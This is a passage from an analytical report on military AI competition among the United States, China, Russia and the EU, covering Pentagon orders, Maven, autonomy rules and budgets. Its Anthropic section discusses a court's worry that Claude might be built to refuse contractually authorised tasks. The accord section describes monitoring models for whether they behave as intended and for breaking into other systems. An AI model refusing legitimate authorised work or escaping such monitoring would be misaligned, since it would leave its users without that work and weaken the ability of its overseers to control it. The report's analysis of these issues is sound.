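Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He told his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. In AI research it means getting a system to do what its makers or users intend, but officials also use it for agreement between offices. In either sense, he was asking his staff to tolerate a risk because of a race. This is close to an instruction to deploy unsafely, as this report defines it, though he did not say how much extra risk he would accept.

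The order set up seven projects and gave each six months to show users a first version. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents to help run battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence into weapons within hours. GenAI.mil gives three million staff access to commercial models.

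Hegseth wants "blockers" eliminated in areas including testing and certification. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Officials must measure how fast systems are deployed, how much people use them and what they add to missions. The public text contains no instruction to count failures or accidents.

The order does not name a rival country. Hegseth refers to "adversaries" and "the enemy", but he attributes the race to the pace of innovation in American companies. In Richardson's equation, his argument is partly about g (the reasons to arm that would exist without a rival) and only partly about k (the reaction to a rival's arms).

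In June, President Trump reinforced the order with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). An article in War on the Rocks describes the approach as adopting AI now and building the supporting systems later. The memorandum tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also requires AI to be reliable and controllable.

Two later documents also take different approaches to safety. In September Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lawyers should finish reviewing such weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and the services may not repeat a safety review unless a change creates new risk. Dropping duplicate reviews reduces safety only slightly if the first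 one was sound. A month earlier, the Pentagon's chief information officer had approved a stricter rule for software, described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any changes that code makes to safety-critical functions.

### The rule on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but does not ban them. On Just Security's reading, the armed forces do not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon. No public report contradicts this, but the Pentagon has not said so directly. Some projects could produce such a weapon, including Project Whiplash, which is developing autonomous armed jet skis.

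Trump's memorandum told the department to update the directive by 3 September 2026 and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the department has issued a new version. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the revision should ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. That could mean tighter human control, or only that weapons must follow their own side's orders, so the instruction to revise the directive does not by itself show that the rule will become looser.

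Projects such as Agent Network expose a gap in the directive that a revision could close. An AI agent might choose sensors, propose targets and send orders to several weapons, none of which is autonomous on its own. Just Security points out that it is unclear where such software falls in the directive's categories. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting. This flexibility also lets a government in a hurry decide that less judgment is appropriate without changing the rule.

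### Budgets and the Maven programme

The Pentagon requested more than $13 billion for autonomous systems in its latest budget, The Indian Express reported in April 2026. Much of this kind of spending goes to aircraft and boats rather than the software that controls them. Spending on AI is harder to total because it is spread over many programmes.

Steckler (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment study *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, puts total American defence appropriations for 2026 at about $1 trillion. The $13 billion would be 1.3 per cent of that. For 2027, Trump requested $1.5 trillion. If Congress granted this in full, spending would grow by about 50 per cent in a year before inflation, far above the 10 per cent that Wallace took as a sign of an arms race. But Wallace's definition also requires rivalry to cause the growth, and the total covers all defence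 spending, including salaries and warships.

The United States began Project Maven in 2017 because its forces were collecting more drone footage, satellite images and intercepted signals than anyone could examine. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who helped to create the project, told reporters, "We had a problem we could not solve without AI". The founding memo also mentioned keeping ahead of increasingly capable adversaries. Google worked on the software until its employees protested, and Palantir took over in 2019.

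An official quoted by Steckler said that computer vision raised the number of targets staff could process a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. These figures do not show how many of the targets were correct. Maven has also spread to allies. Poland agreed in November 2026 to pay about $300 million for five years' use, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*.

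Maven's growth is weak evidence of a race, because an army with more images than it can review would want this software even without a serious rival. Rivalry may have affected the pace, but the demand came from the amount of data the army had.

### What slows adoption

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, drew on his own service and on interviews with officials, engineers and people with experience in Ukraine. He identifies eight kinds of obstacle to military AI: technical limits, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, fitting new systems into units, and human oversight. His main example is autonomous drones. Image-recognition models that can run on a drone perform about 30 per cent worse than the laboratory versions, because a small aircraft can carry only limited computing power and battery capacity.

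Fear of falling behind China did not make the Pentagon fast enough to meet its target for the Replicator programme. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced the programme in 2023 to counter China's advantage in numbers, and promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 the Pentagon had received only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had struggled in Ukraine. Officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that the armed services insisted on their usual contracts and that a committee of officers, some of whom lacked the technical expertise, chose the aircraft.

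Some of these obstacles also protect soldiers and civilians. Testing accounts for about 21 per cent of the development cost of fixed-wing aircraft and 15 per cent for guided weapons, according to RAND figures that Steckler cites. Skipping it can waste time as well as endanger people. The American missile-defence system THAAD repeatedly failed tests in the 1990s, and its manufacturer, Lockheed, told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame. The army did not field it until 2008, 16 years after the first contract. Steckler also describes a warship captain who put off installing an AI update during the 2024 fighting with Yemen's Houthis, unsure how it would behave in combat. An official focused on fast adoption could count that decision as a delay, though it may have been sensible.

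The strongest sign of weaker safeguards in Steckler's study is a May 2025 memo in which Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office by nearly 74 per cent and its budget by 80 per cent. Two former directors of testing warned that troops could get "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". The cut reduces the department's ability to find faults, but the evidence does not show that rivalry was the reason for it. Hegseth presented it mainly as a way to remove duplication and save money, and he made it four months before China's parade.

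Steckler would speed up contracting and accept more failures with cheap drones, but keep rigorous testing for complex systems and human authority over the use of force. His interviews are good evidence of where programmes stall, though they cannot show how many accidents each safeguard prevents. He expects software to spread more easily than drones, so the obstacles that stall programmes may protect less against a faulty targeting program than against a faulty aircraft.

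### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's January order gave the department 180 days to write "any lawful use" into its contracts for AI services. Anthropic, whose model Claude was already running in Maven, refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Negotiations broke down in February, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would treat the company as a supply chain risk. He issued the formal decision four days later, on 3 March.

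Two courts have since reached different conclusions. In the summer a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon's views on the use of AI. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 25 September an appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon, by two votes to one, over a designation under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that the company might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised by contract. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but ruled that the law concerns a supplier's actions, not its motives. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Other federal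 agencies may still use it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

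Seventeen former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations have supported Anthropic. They argue that the ruling could cut the government off from some of the most capable AI while it competes with China, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also argue that no developer can keep a promise to build safe products if the Pentagon can punish any safeguard it dislikes.

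The Pentagon reasonably argues that a private company should not decide in the middle of a war which lawful missions its software will support. The former officials argue just as reasonably that the government could have bought from another supplier without blacklisting this one. Neither argument depends on whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon, which matters most for safety.

A supplier's limits are a weak safeguard if the buyer can easily switch to another supplier. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon did not expand its staff or facilities for evaluating models to match. In a June memorandum, Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy. Developers that want military contracts now have a financial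 reason to offer fewer restrictions than their competitors, so competition between companies could lower safety even if China's behavior does not change.

### Chinese doctrine and purchases

Chinese military writers divide modernisation into three stages: mechanisation, the addition of networks and sensors, and "intelligentisation", which adds AI to weapons, planning and command. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". In 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that the armed forces should develop unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities faster. By then Chinese strategists had spent years studying American programmes, including Maven, so rivalry influenced Chinese thinking well before the parade alarmed American officials.

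In 2021, Ryan Fedasiuk and two colleagues at the research centre CSET examined about 66,000 Chinese military procurement records from eight months of 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. They estimated that the Chinese army was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on such equipment. Autonomous vehicles and intelligence analysis were more common purchases than command software. The estimate is a minimum, because the most sensitive contracts are secret. Bloomberg Government counted $5 billion for American AI research in the 2020 fiscal year, but it used a different definition, so the two figures don't show which country was ahead.

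A second CSET study, published in 2025, covered 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. Long-established state-owned defence companies still won the most contracts, but about three quarters of the organisations that won two or more reported no state ownership. This supports the claim that China has drawn private firms into defence work through a policy known as civil-military fusion.

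Chinese forces can also use open models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen army tenders that year had mentioned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had already shown a military vehicle that it said used one. The tenders and the vehicle show interest in the technology, but they don't prove that it works in the field. The developer of a downloaded model cannot switch it off or enforce limits on its use, so a dispute like Anthropic's could hardly arise, and the safeguard of a developer's limits would not exist.

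In an article carried by The Indian Express, two American officials said that China was experimenting with letting AI make battlefield decisions by itself, and was developing groups of dozens of drones that could coordinate attacks without human input. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, replied that China favoured "a prudent and responsible attitude". Both statements could be true, since China could run these experiments and still be cautious about deployment.

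### Reasons for Chinese caution

In 2024 Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI. He found concerns that systems would be unreliable in combat, that the army lacked realistic data and good ways of testing, and that an enemy could attack its networks. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its forces have less data than American forces to train their systems on and less experience of how such systems fail. Hegseth's order lists data from two decades of American operations as an advantage "that no other military can replicate". The Chinese writers generally want the problems they describe solved so that China can use more AI, and their caution may fade once that happens.

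Chinese soldiers are also training to exploit the weaknesses of American systems. Steckler cites a report that they practise "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and striking the computers that process it. An officer who learns in drills how easily he can fool an opponent's algorithms may also trust his own side's less.

The Communist Party's need to keep command of the army is a more lasting reason for restraint. The Chinese army serves the Party rather than the state. In most units a commander shares authority with a political commissar, and Party committees make the major decisions. A weapon that chose its own targets would make some of those decisions in their place, and the Party could not discipline it for disloyalty.

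This reason applies much less to decision-support systems. Chinese leaders have complained for years that many officers cannot judge a situation or make an operational decision, and software could help these officers or let superiors in Beijing supervise them more closely. The Party might therefore resist autonomous weapons while welcoming command software. People would formally remain in control, but poorly prepared officers might accept every recommendation the software produces.

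### The parade and the Ohio factory

The best-documented American reaction to Chinese military computing followed the September 2025 parade, when Anduril, under pressure from the Pentagon, began producing the Fury aircraft in Ohio three months early. However, the aircraft's earlier history makes the parade look less important.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | The US Air Force chooses Anduril and General Atomics to build prototypes |
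| January 2025 | Anduril announces the Ohio factory |
| September 2025 | China shows its drones at the parade |
| October 2025 | Fury makes its first flight |
| March 2026 | Production begins in Ohio |
| July 2026 | Military Times reports the aircraft's first live-fire test |

The aircraft and the factory were both planned before the parade, so neither was a response to it. At most, the parade explains why production started three months sooner, about 23 months after the Air Force's choice instead of about 26.

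Even those three months may have had other causes. One unnamed defence official linked the early start to closing the gap with China, but Hegseth's general order to accelerate came out between the parade and the start of production, and a company has commercial reasons to finish a factory early. The officials spoke to reporters at about the time the administration was asking Congress for a record defence budget, when evidence of a Chinese lead would have supported the request. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, described AI weapons as a deterrent, but he also profits from demand for them.

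The United States and China were probably reacting to each other. In 2021 a Chinese company displayed a drone, the FH-97, that closely resembled the American Valkyrie, which first flew in 2019. The aircraft that alarmed the Pentagon in 2025 may therefore have come from a Chinese effort to match an American idea, and each government could then cite the other's aircraft to justify its own.

On balance, the evidence suggests that the United States reacted modestly to China. Competition with China affected the programme's pace and gave officials a justification, but a programme of this kind would have existed without the parade. The officials may also have been wrong about the gap, as their predecessors were about Soviet missiles. Observers at a parade can see what an aircraft looks like, but not whether its software can fly a mission.

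Starting production early is also poor evidence of unsafe deployment. Anduril began production about four months before the report of a live-fire test, so engineers may have to modify aircraft already built. That can be expensive, but it endangers people only if the Air Force sends the aircraft into service before fixing any faults.

### Chips and copied models

Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The controls are meant to lengthen the American lead by limiting the computing power Chinese developers have to train and run frontier models. They work slowly because developers can keep using the chips they already have.

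Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that China has found a way around them, called distillation. A developer sends many questions to a capable model, the teacher, and trains a second model, the student, to imitate the answers. The student picks up much of the teacher's ability without repeating all the expensive work of learning it from raw data. Because the developer needs only the teacher's answers, distillation can work even when the teacher's inner workings are secret.

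Elbaum cites the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by which of two answers people prefer, as evidence that the lead is shrinking. The gap between the best American and Chinese models on Arena fell from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent in 2026. A small gap there does not mean that the two armies are equally able to use AI, and Elbaum accepts that a good model is only one of the things an army needs.

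Elbaum also compares a 2023 Stanford experiment, which cost $600, with the training of Meta's Llama model, which cost $82,000. This overstates the saving, because the Stanford team started with the finished Llama and trained it further on answers from an OpenAI model, so the $600 came on top of the $82,000. Distillation can help a follower catch up considerably faster, but the follower still needs a good model to start from and enough chips to run the resulting model for a whole army.

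To protect the lead, Elbaum proposes that the Pentagon place liaison staff in AI companies and get exclusive use of important new models before their public release. It would then quickly adapt them to military data, with automated safety checks. Testers' 30 days now start only at public release, so exclusive access could give them extra weeks. If the department didn't use that time for testing, commanders could instead get an untested model sooner.

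Participants in the American debate are too confident that a longer lead over China would make the world safer. Chip controls combined with successful distillation could leave China only slightly behind. Washington could not relax with the gap that small, but Beijing would still be far enough behind to feel insecure. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a hostile rival is most dangerous in this position.

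### China as an argument against limits

American officials rarely dismiss safety, but they usually argue that delay is also dangerous because China will not wait. The administration's AI Action Plan, which Steckler quotes, states that the armed forces must "aggressively adopt" AI to maintain US military preeminence. Steckler also attributes congressional support for faster procurement to competition with China and the war in Ukraine. Some of the procurement changes became law in the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year.

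People can cite the race with China to support opposite policies. The Pentagon's supporters can say that a company's restrictions weaken the United States against China, while the former officials in the Anthropic case say that excluding the company is what weakens the country. Opponents of chip exports cite the race, and so do exporters who want China to depend on American technology. Beyond citing the race, each side still has to show that its policy would preserve the lead and that the lead is worth the risk.

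The White House has accepted only voluntary limits. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general, in line with an order on wording that Trump gave federal agencies the same day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed four days after his company lost to the Pentagon in court.

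Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers of protection. Companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty, and he has resisted calls for new safety rules.

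None of the four layers covers what an army does with a model after buying it. The companies promised to monitor alignment during training and deployment, while Hegseth had told his department in January to worry less about imperfect alignment than about delay. An outside auditor might make military use safer by finding a fault the Pentagon would otherwise have missed. But the auditor would be testing the company's controls, and the department could still connect the model to a weapon the auditor had never seen.

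The accord is nevertheless evidence against the strongest form of the China argument, that no American company can risk accepting checks while a rival is close behind. Six American companies publicly accepted checks even though they compete with one another and their country competes with China. The evidence would be stronger if the accord limited how fast the companies may go, or if auditors had already delayed a release.

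### Secret plans and unfinished orders

Hegseth's order has a classified annex, and some of the projects it accelerates appear only there or in other secret documents. China publishes even less. Researchers can read orders and count tenders, but the programmes that would matter most in a war are the least likely to appear in either. If a system is missing from the public record, it may not exist, or the government may be hiding it.

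The public also has little access to some of the advice that shapes American plans. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a panel that will recommend how to keep the country's military advantage. Its leaders include Luckey, Elon Musk and the former politician Newt Gingrich. In November a federal judge called the panel's work "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered it to preserve its records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). Three watchdog groups are suing over the lack of openness and possible conflicts of interest. If the panel recommends more autonomous weapons and cites China as the reason, the public may be unable to tell whether its members relied on intelligence or acted out of commercial interest.

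Official papers can also make a system look more successful than it was. From 2014 the US Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, which could not take off as quickly or fly in the same weather. In 2021 the Army named the squadron in which Steckler served its best aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. Some units, however, left their Shadows behind when they deployed. The Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after announcing that it would end the programme.

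Governments also write such documents for several audiences. Hegseth may have used the phrase "Military AI Dominance" to hurry his own staff, attract companies and impress Congress, as well as to warn Beijing. Chinese planners can read the order but cannot easily see which parts of it the Pentagon has carried out. The order could therefore persuade China to speed up even if it changes little in American units.

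## Official documents and spending: Russia and the European Union

Russia and the European Union both trail the United States and China in frontier AI, so neither can keep pace by building the best models. Russia is at war and needs cheap drones that work now more than better ones next year. EU governments are rearming to deter a war, but much of the software they want comes from the United States, an ally they are no longer sure they can rely on.

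### Russia's ambitions and its means

In a lesson that opened the 2017 school year, Putin said that whoever leads in AI will be the "ruler of the world". He also warned of threats that are hard to predict, according to Meyer (2017), *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. On 26 November 2026 he took back much of his claim about AI leadership, telling a conference in Moscow that even the latest generation of AI does not guarantee technological superiority, according to TASS's *IN BRIEF*. This view is convenient for a country that has fallen behind, but it matches what Russia has been doing.

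Russia adopted its national AI strategy in 2019 and revised it in February 2024. The strategy names the United States and China as the leaders and does not aim to overtake them. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) draws on Russian documents, more than 150 Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, and concludes that Russia concentrates on applying AI that others have invented.

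The strategy's target for computing power shows how far behind Russia is. Russia plans to grow from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations a second) by 2030. Between 1,000 and 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, introduced in 2022, could provide 1 exaflop, depending on how precise the calculations have to be. Some American data centres have more than 100,000 of these chips.

Russian developers therefore adapt downloadable foreign models, namely the American Llama, the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek, and models from the French company Mistral. The French government is relying on Mistral to reduce France's dependence on foreign AI.

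Putin also worries about dependence. In his November speech he recalled a foreign "button" that stops everything working when pressed, and he has insisted that defence must use only Russian AI. Downloaded models have no such button, but Russian engineers may not know what faults or biases the models contain. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, the official position is that foreign AI in the armed forces is unacceptable but unavoidable for now.

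The dependence is greater in hardware. Bondar searched a Ukrainian military intelligence database of parts recovered from Russian weapons and found 705 drone components that could support AI. American companies made 57 per cent of the processors, 69 per cent of the memory and 38 per cent of the sensors. China's share of all 705 components was below 9 per cent. The database lists the maker's home country but not who sold the part to Russia, and a capable processor in a drone does not prove that the drone used it for AI.

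Sanctions may also have influenced the kind of AI that Russia builds. Governments can block the sale of thousands of data-centre chips more easily than the trade in small commercial processors, which fit in a drone. Small models that run on the drone itself are therefore more practical for Russia than large ones.

### The drone forces since 2024

Defence Minister Andrei Belousov founded the Rubicon centre in August 2024 to bring scattered drone projects under one command. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026), this was partly a response to Ukraine's specialised drone units. Rubicon develops and buys drones, trains crews and fights. Manufacturers deliver to it directly and get feedback from its crews, so faults are fixed faster. It grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 a year later, and is authorised to grow to 9,000.

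Russia then created a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces. Belousov said in December 2024 that the branch would be complete by the third quarter of 2025, but The Insider (2025) could not establish when it formally began. In *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare*, the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service dates Putin's order to the autumn of 2025 and expects about 190 battalions. The branch had roughly 87,000 people at the end of 2025 and planned to reach 165,000 by the end of 2026, but by June 2026 it was missing its monthly recruitment quotas.

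Putin has been inconsistent about whether Russia is behind. In April 2025 he admitted that Russia did not have enough drones to gain superiority at the front, according to PISM's *Russia and Belarus Creating Drone Corps*. Seven weeks later he said he did not think Russia was lagging in any way.

Earlier plans for robotic forces were much more ambitious. A widely reported goal from the 2010s was for robots to make up 30 per cent of Russian military equipment by 2025. Russia has published no count that would show whether it met this goal, but scattered figures for ground robots suggest that it fell far short. Belousov said that the army received "several hundred" of them in 2024 and would receive about ten times as many in 2025, according to Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia’s growing combat ground robot fleet*. In May 2026 the army was still testing what the robots could do and had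 trouble staying in contact with them, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* (2026).

The drone maker Kronshtadt also promised more than it delivered. In 2021 it presented Grom, a large combat drone that would direct up to ten smaller ones and reassign their tasks in flight. Grom was still in development in 2024, and by August 2025 industry observers expected the company to go bankrupt. Bondar found no evidence that anyone had fielded a swarm of this kind. Russia readily tries unfinished equipment in combat, so the swarm's absence probably means that it does not work.

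### Software for commanders

Russia spent about two decades trying to build one automated system to connect every sensor, commander and weapon. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* attributes the slow progress mainly to organisation. Soviet-era institutes with expertise in building missiles are poor at writing software, and some still use paper questionnaires to find out what users need. A tactical version went into production by 2018, but in the field its data links were unreliable and jamming disrupted them. In early 2025, Russian military scholars judged their forces to be one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in managing drones.

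Volunteers filled part of the gap with Glaz/Groza, software that lets a drone operator place a crosshair on a target and mark it with one click. The coordinates appear on a colleague's tablet, the program calculates how to aim the gun, and an officer sends the order to the crew. After the first shell lands, the operator marks the impact and the program corrects the aim. The process now takes minutes instead of hours. People still choose the target and order the shot, but they have less time to notice a mistake.

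The official successor is Svod, which is meant to give everyone from platoon level upwards the same maps, satellite images and reports. Belousov, the minister in charge, said that a trial in one group of forces had succeeded and that the other groups would receive Svod in stages by September 2026, according to the Russian news site www1.ru (2025). His statement is weak evidence that Svod works under jamming, given what happened to the earlier system.

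Russian military writers want AI to forecast losses and the speed of an advance, and to suggest plans, while commanders make the decisions. AI that can do this is still some way off. The writers consider image recognition close to ready or already usable in the field, but say text analysis is still at the earliest stages of research. The lack of usable text analysis holds back staff work, because commanders spend more than 55 per cent of their planning time on documents.

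Haste has already made some of this software unsafe. Russian troops who lacked a military mapping program used AlpineQuest, an app for hikers, to mark targets and positions. In early 2025, a version containing spyware spread among them and sent out their locations and files. This is close to unsafe deployment, but the pressure came from troops who urgently needed a map and would have needed one whatever other powers were building.

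### Why a weaker power turns to cheap autonomy and nuclear weapons

Russia cannot match NATO's conventional forces weapon for weapon. The five biggest military spenders in the EU together outspend it, although lower Russian costs for soldiers and equipment narrow the gap. Cheap drones help Russia because stopping one may cost the defender more than building it cost the attacker. The Molniya attack drone, made of foam and plywood, reportedly cost about $300 at first, while the more sophisticated Lancet costs around $50,000.

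Autonomy means these drones need fewer people and are harder to jam. Putin told the November conference that AI could help Russia overcome its shortage of labour. Once an operator has locked a Molniya onto a target, a simple vision program can finish the attack if the signal fails. Engineers went further with the V2U, which Bondar considers a probable fully autonomous weapon already used in combat. During 2025 they removed its modem, so the enemy has no signal to jam, but operators can no longer control the drone or call it back.

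Nuclear weapons also compensate for Russia's conventional weakness by making it too dangerous for an opponent to try to defeat Russia. In 2018 Putin presented Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo, among several weapons meant to get past American missile defences. Poseidon would have to navigate for long periods without contact while crossing an ocean underwater. Like Perimeter, it is meant to guarantee that Russia can retaliate.

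Russia's armaments programme for 2027 to 2036 provides for AI in the strategic nuclear forces, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The programme is secret, so the AI's role could be anything from planning repairs to assessing a missile warning. A government that fears a disarming strike may want a faster response, though it can wait longer before responding if its mobile launchers and submarines can survive an attack.

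### A budget with large gaps

Russia plans to spend 17.1 trillion roubles (about $203 billion) on defence in 2027, according to government documents seen by Reuters and reported in The Moscow Times' *Russia Raises 2027 Military Spending by 27%, Budget Documents Show* (2026). The 27 per cent in the title is the increase over the 13.5 trillion previously planned for 2027, while the increase over the 12.1 trillion budgeted for 2026 is 41 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Unprecedented spending* puts the three-year total at 50 trillion, which implies that spending would fall slightly after 2027, to an average of about 16.5 trillion a year.

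Nobody outside the government can say how much Russia actually spent on defence in 2026, because the figure is secret. According to Defence24's *The highest defence budget since the fall of the USSR*, the federal government spent 40.2 trillion roubles in 2024 but disclosed the purpose of only 30.2 trillion. The defence ministry's public spending was 5.6 trillion, and it also spent an unknown part of the secret 10 trillion, so its total could be anywhere between 5.6 and 15.6 trillion.

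Russia publishes no total for military AI either. Growth of 41 per cent would easily pass Wallace's test for an arms race, but most of the money pays for the war in Ukraine, and it is impossible to tell from the budget how much is a response to American or Chinese military computing. Russia's drone forces are better evidence that it is reacting to a rival, but that rival is Ukraine, which is not one of the four powers.

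Ukraine's drone units helped to prompt Russia to form its own, which are now a reason for Europe to hurry. The Estonian service reports new Russian drone units near Estonia's borders and tells allies to prepare for an enemy that uses unmanned systems on land, at sea and in the air at once. The NATO Command and Control Centre of Excellence urges the alliance's land forces to adapt quickly to Russian advances in digital systems and AI.

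### Who decides in Europe

In the EU, national governments make the decisions that matter most for safety. They buy the weapons and set the rules for using them, and the EU treaty makes national security their sole responsibility. Their ministers usually need unanimity to decide on military policy together. The European Commission proposes laws and manages funds for the defence industry, but it cannot pay for military operations from the EU budget. The European Defence Agency helps governments plan and buy together but cannot overrule them.

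NATO is separate from the EU, though 23 of the 27 EU members belong to it. It plans their common defence and runs the headquarters that would direct that defence. The EU could therefore fund the research for a targeting program that Germany buys and a NATO commander uses in war, and none of them would be responsible for its safety at every stage.

The Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief published a white paper on defence on 19 March 2025. They called Russia a fundamental threat for the foreseeable future. They also said the United States considers itself overcommitted in Europe and wants to reduce its traditional role there. Their priorities include military AI, quantum technology, cyber defence and electronic warfare, and they said competitors are investing heavily in these fields.

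Most of the money would come from national governments. The accompanying plan proposed mobilising up to €800 billion, of which about €650 billion would come from letting governments exceed the EU's usual limits on borrowing. The Union offered €150 billion in loans under the SAFE programme, which ministers approved that May. These figures are ceilings for defence as a whole, so they do not show how much will go to AI.

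Under SAFE's conditions, at least 65 per cent of a product's components, by cost, must come from the EU, a few associated European countries or Ukraine. For AI and other advanced systems, the supplier must also be free to change the design without restrictions from an outside country. An American company that kept control of its software's design could hardly meet that condition. The rule is about independence, and it would exclude the company's software however safe it was.

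### European projects and national champions

The European Defence Fund pays for joint research and development. It has €7.3 billion for 2021 to 2027, or about €1 billion a year, while member states spent €343 billion on defence in 2024. One of its projects, FaRADAI, received €18 million to develop AI that works with little data and resists deception. Another, EU-GUARDIAN, received €13.5 million to automate the defence of military networks. Both grants are much smaller than Poland's $300 million contract for Maven, though that contract is for a finished product rather than research. In 2022 the Fund also invited proposals for a common command and control system for the Union's military missions.

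France wants to control every part of its military AI, from computers to models. In 2024 its defence ministry created an AI agency, AMIAD, with a planned budget of about €300 million a year. AMIAD has a classified supercomputer near Paris, so it can train models on secret data without using a foreign company's servers. The ministry has also signed a framework agreement with Mistral that gives the armed forces access to the company's models. But even France is not fully independent. Its domestic intelligence service has relied on Palantir's software since 2016.

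Germany spends more than France and depends more on competition between companies. It spent €90.6 billion on defence in 2024, compared with France's €59.6 billion, and in 2025 it loosened its constitutional limit on debt to spend more. In December 2025 parliament approved Uranos, a project that will use AI to combine sensor data for the German brigade in Lithuania. The brigade is near Russian and Belarusian territory, so the Russian threat is a plausible reason for the project's pace.

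The best-known German company in the field is Helsing, founded in Munich in 2021. It makes the HX-2 attack drone, and in 2025 its software flew a Swedish Gripen fighter in tests with a safety pilot on board. Helsing and Mistral agreed in February 2025 to develop defence models together. Chatham House expects military demand to help smaller AI industries like Europe's grow, especially if buyers begin to prefer adequate, cheaper models to the most advanced ones.

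### What the AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most comprehensive AI law among the four powers. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. Lawmakers argued that national security is the member states' responsibility and that international law is the better framework for regulating military force.

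The exclusion depends on how a system is used. If an army lends a surveillance drone to the border police, the Act applies to the police use. If a company sells the same program to hospitals and armies, the Act covers only its use in hospitals. Mistral must therefore meet the Act's requirements for the general models it sells in Europe, but those requirements do not cover a French officer's use of one in a command post.

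The law of war requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians and forbids attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm. Under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state must check whether a new weapon would be lawful before adopting it. All EU members have joined the protocol. Russia has also joined, which suggests that the text alone does little to guarantee compliance. Governments do not have to publish these reviews, and it is debatable whether a program that only recommends targets counts as a weapon.

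The European Defence Fund may not support the development of lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over selecting and attacking human targets, though it may fund research into early warning and countermeasures. The rule binds only projects that seek the Fund's money, so a government that pays for the same weapon itself does not have to follow it. The Fund also does not supervise how an army uses a product years later.

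National policy fills part of this gap. In 2021 France's defence ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted partly autonomous ones that remain under a commander's control. The European Defence Agency published principles for trustworthy military AI in May 2025, but they are advisory, so EU citizens still have less legal protection from software that sorts military targets than from software that sorts job applications.

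### NATO buys Maven

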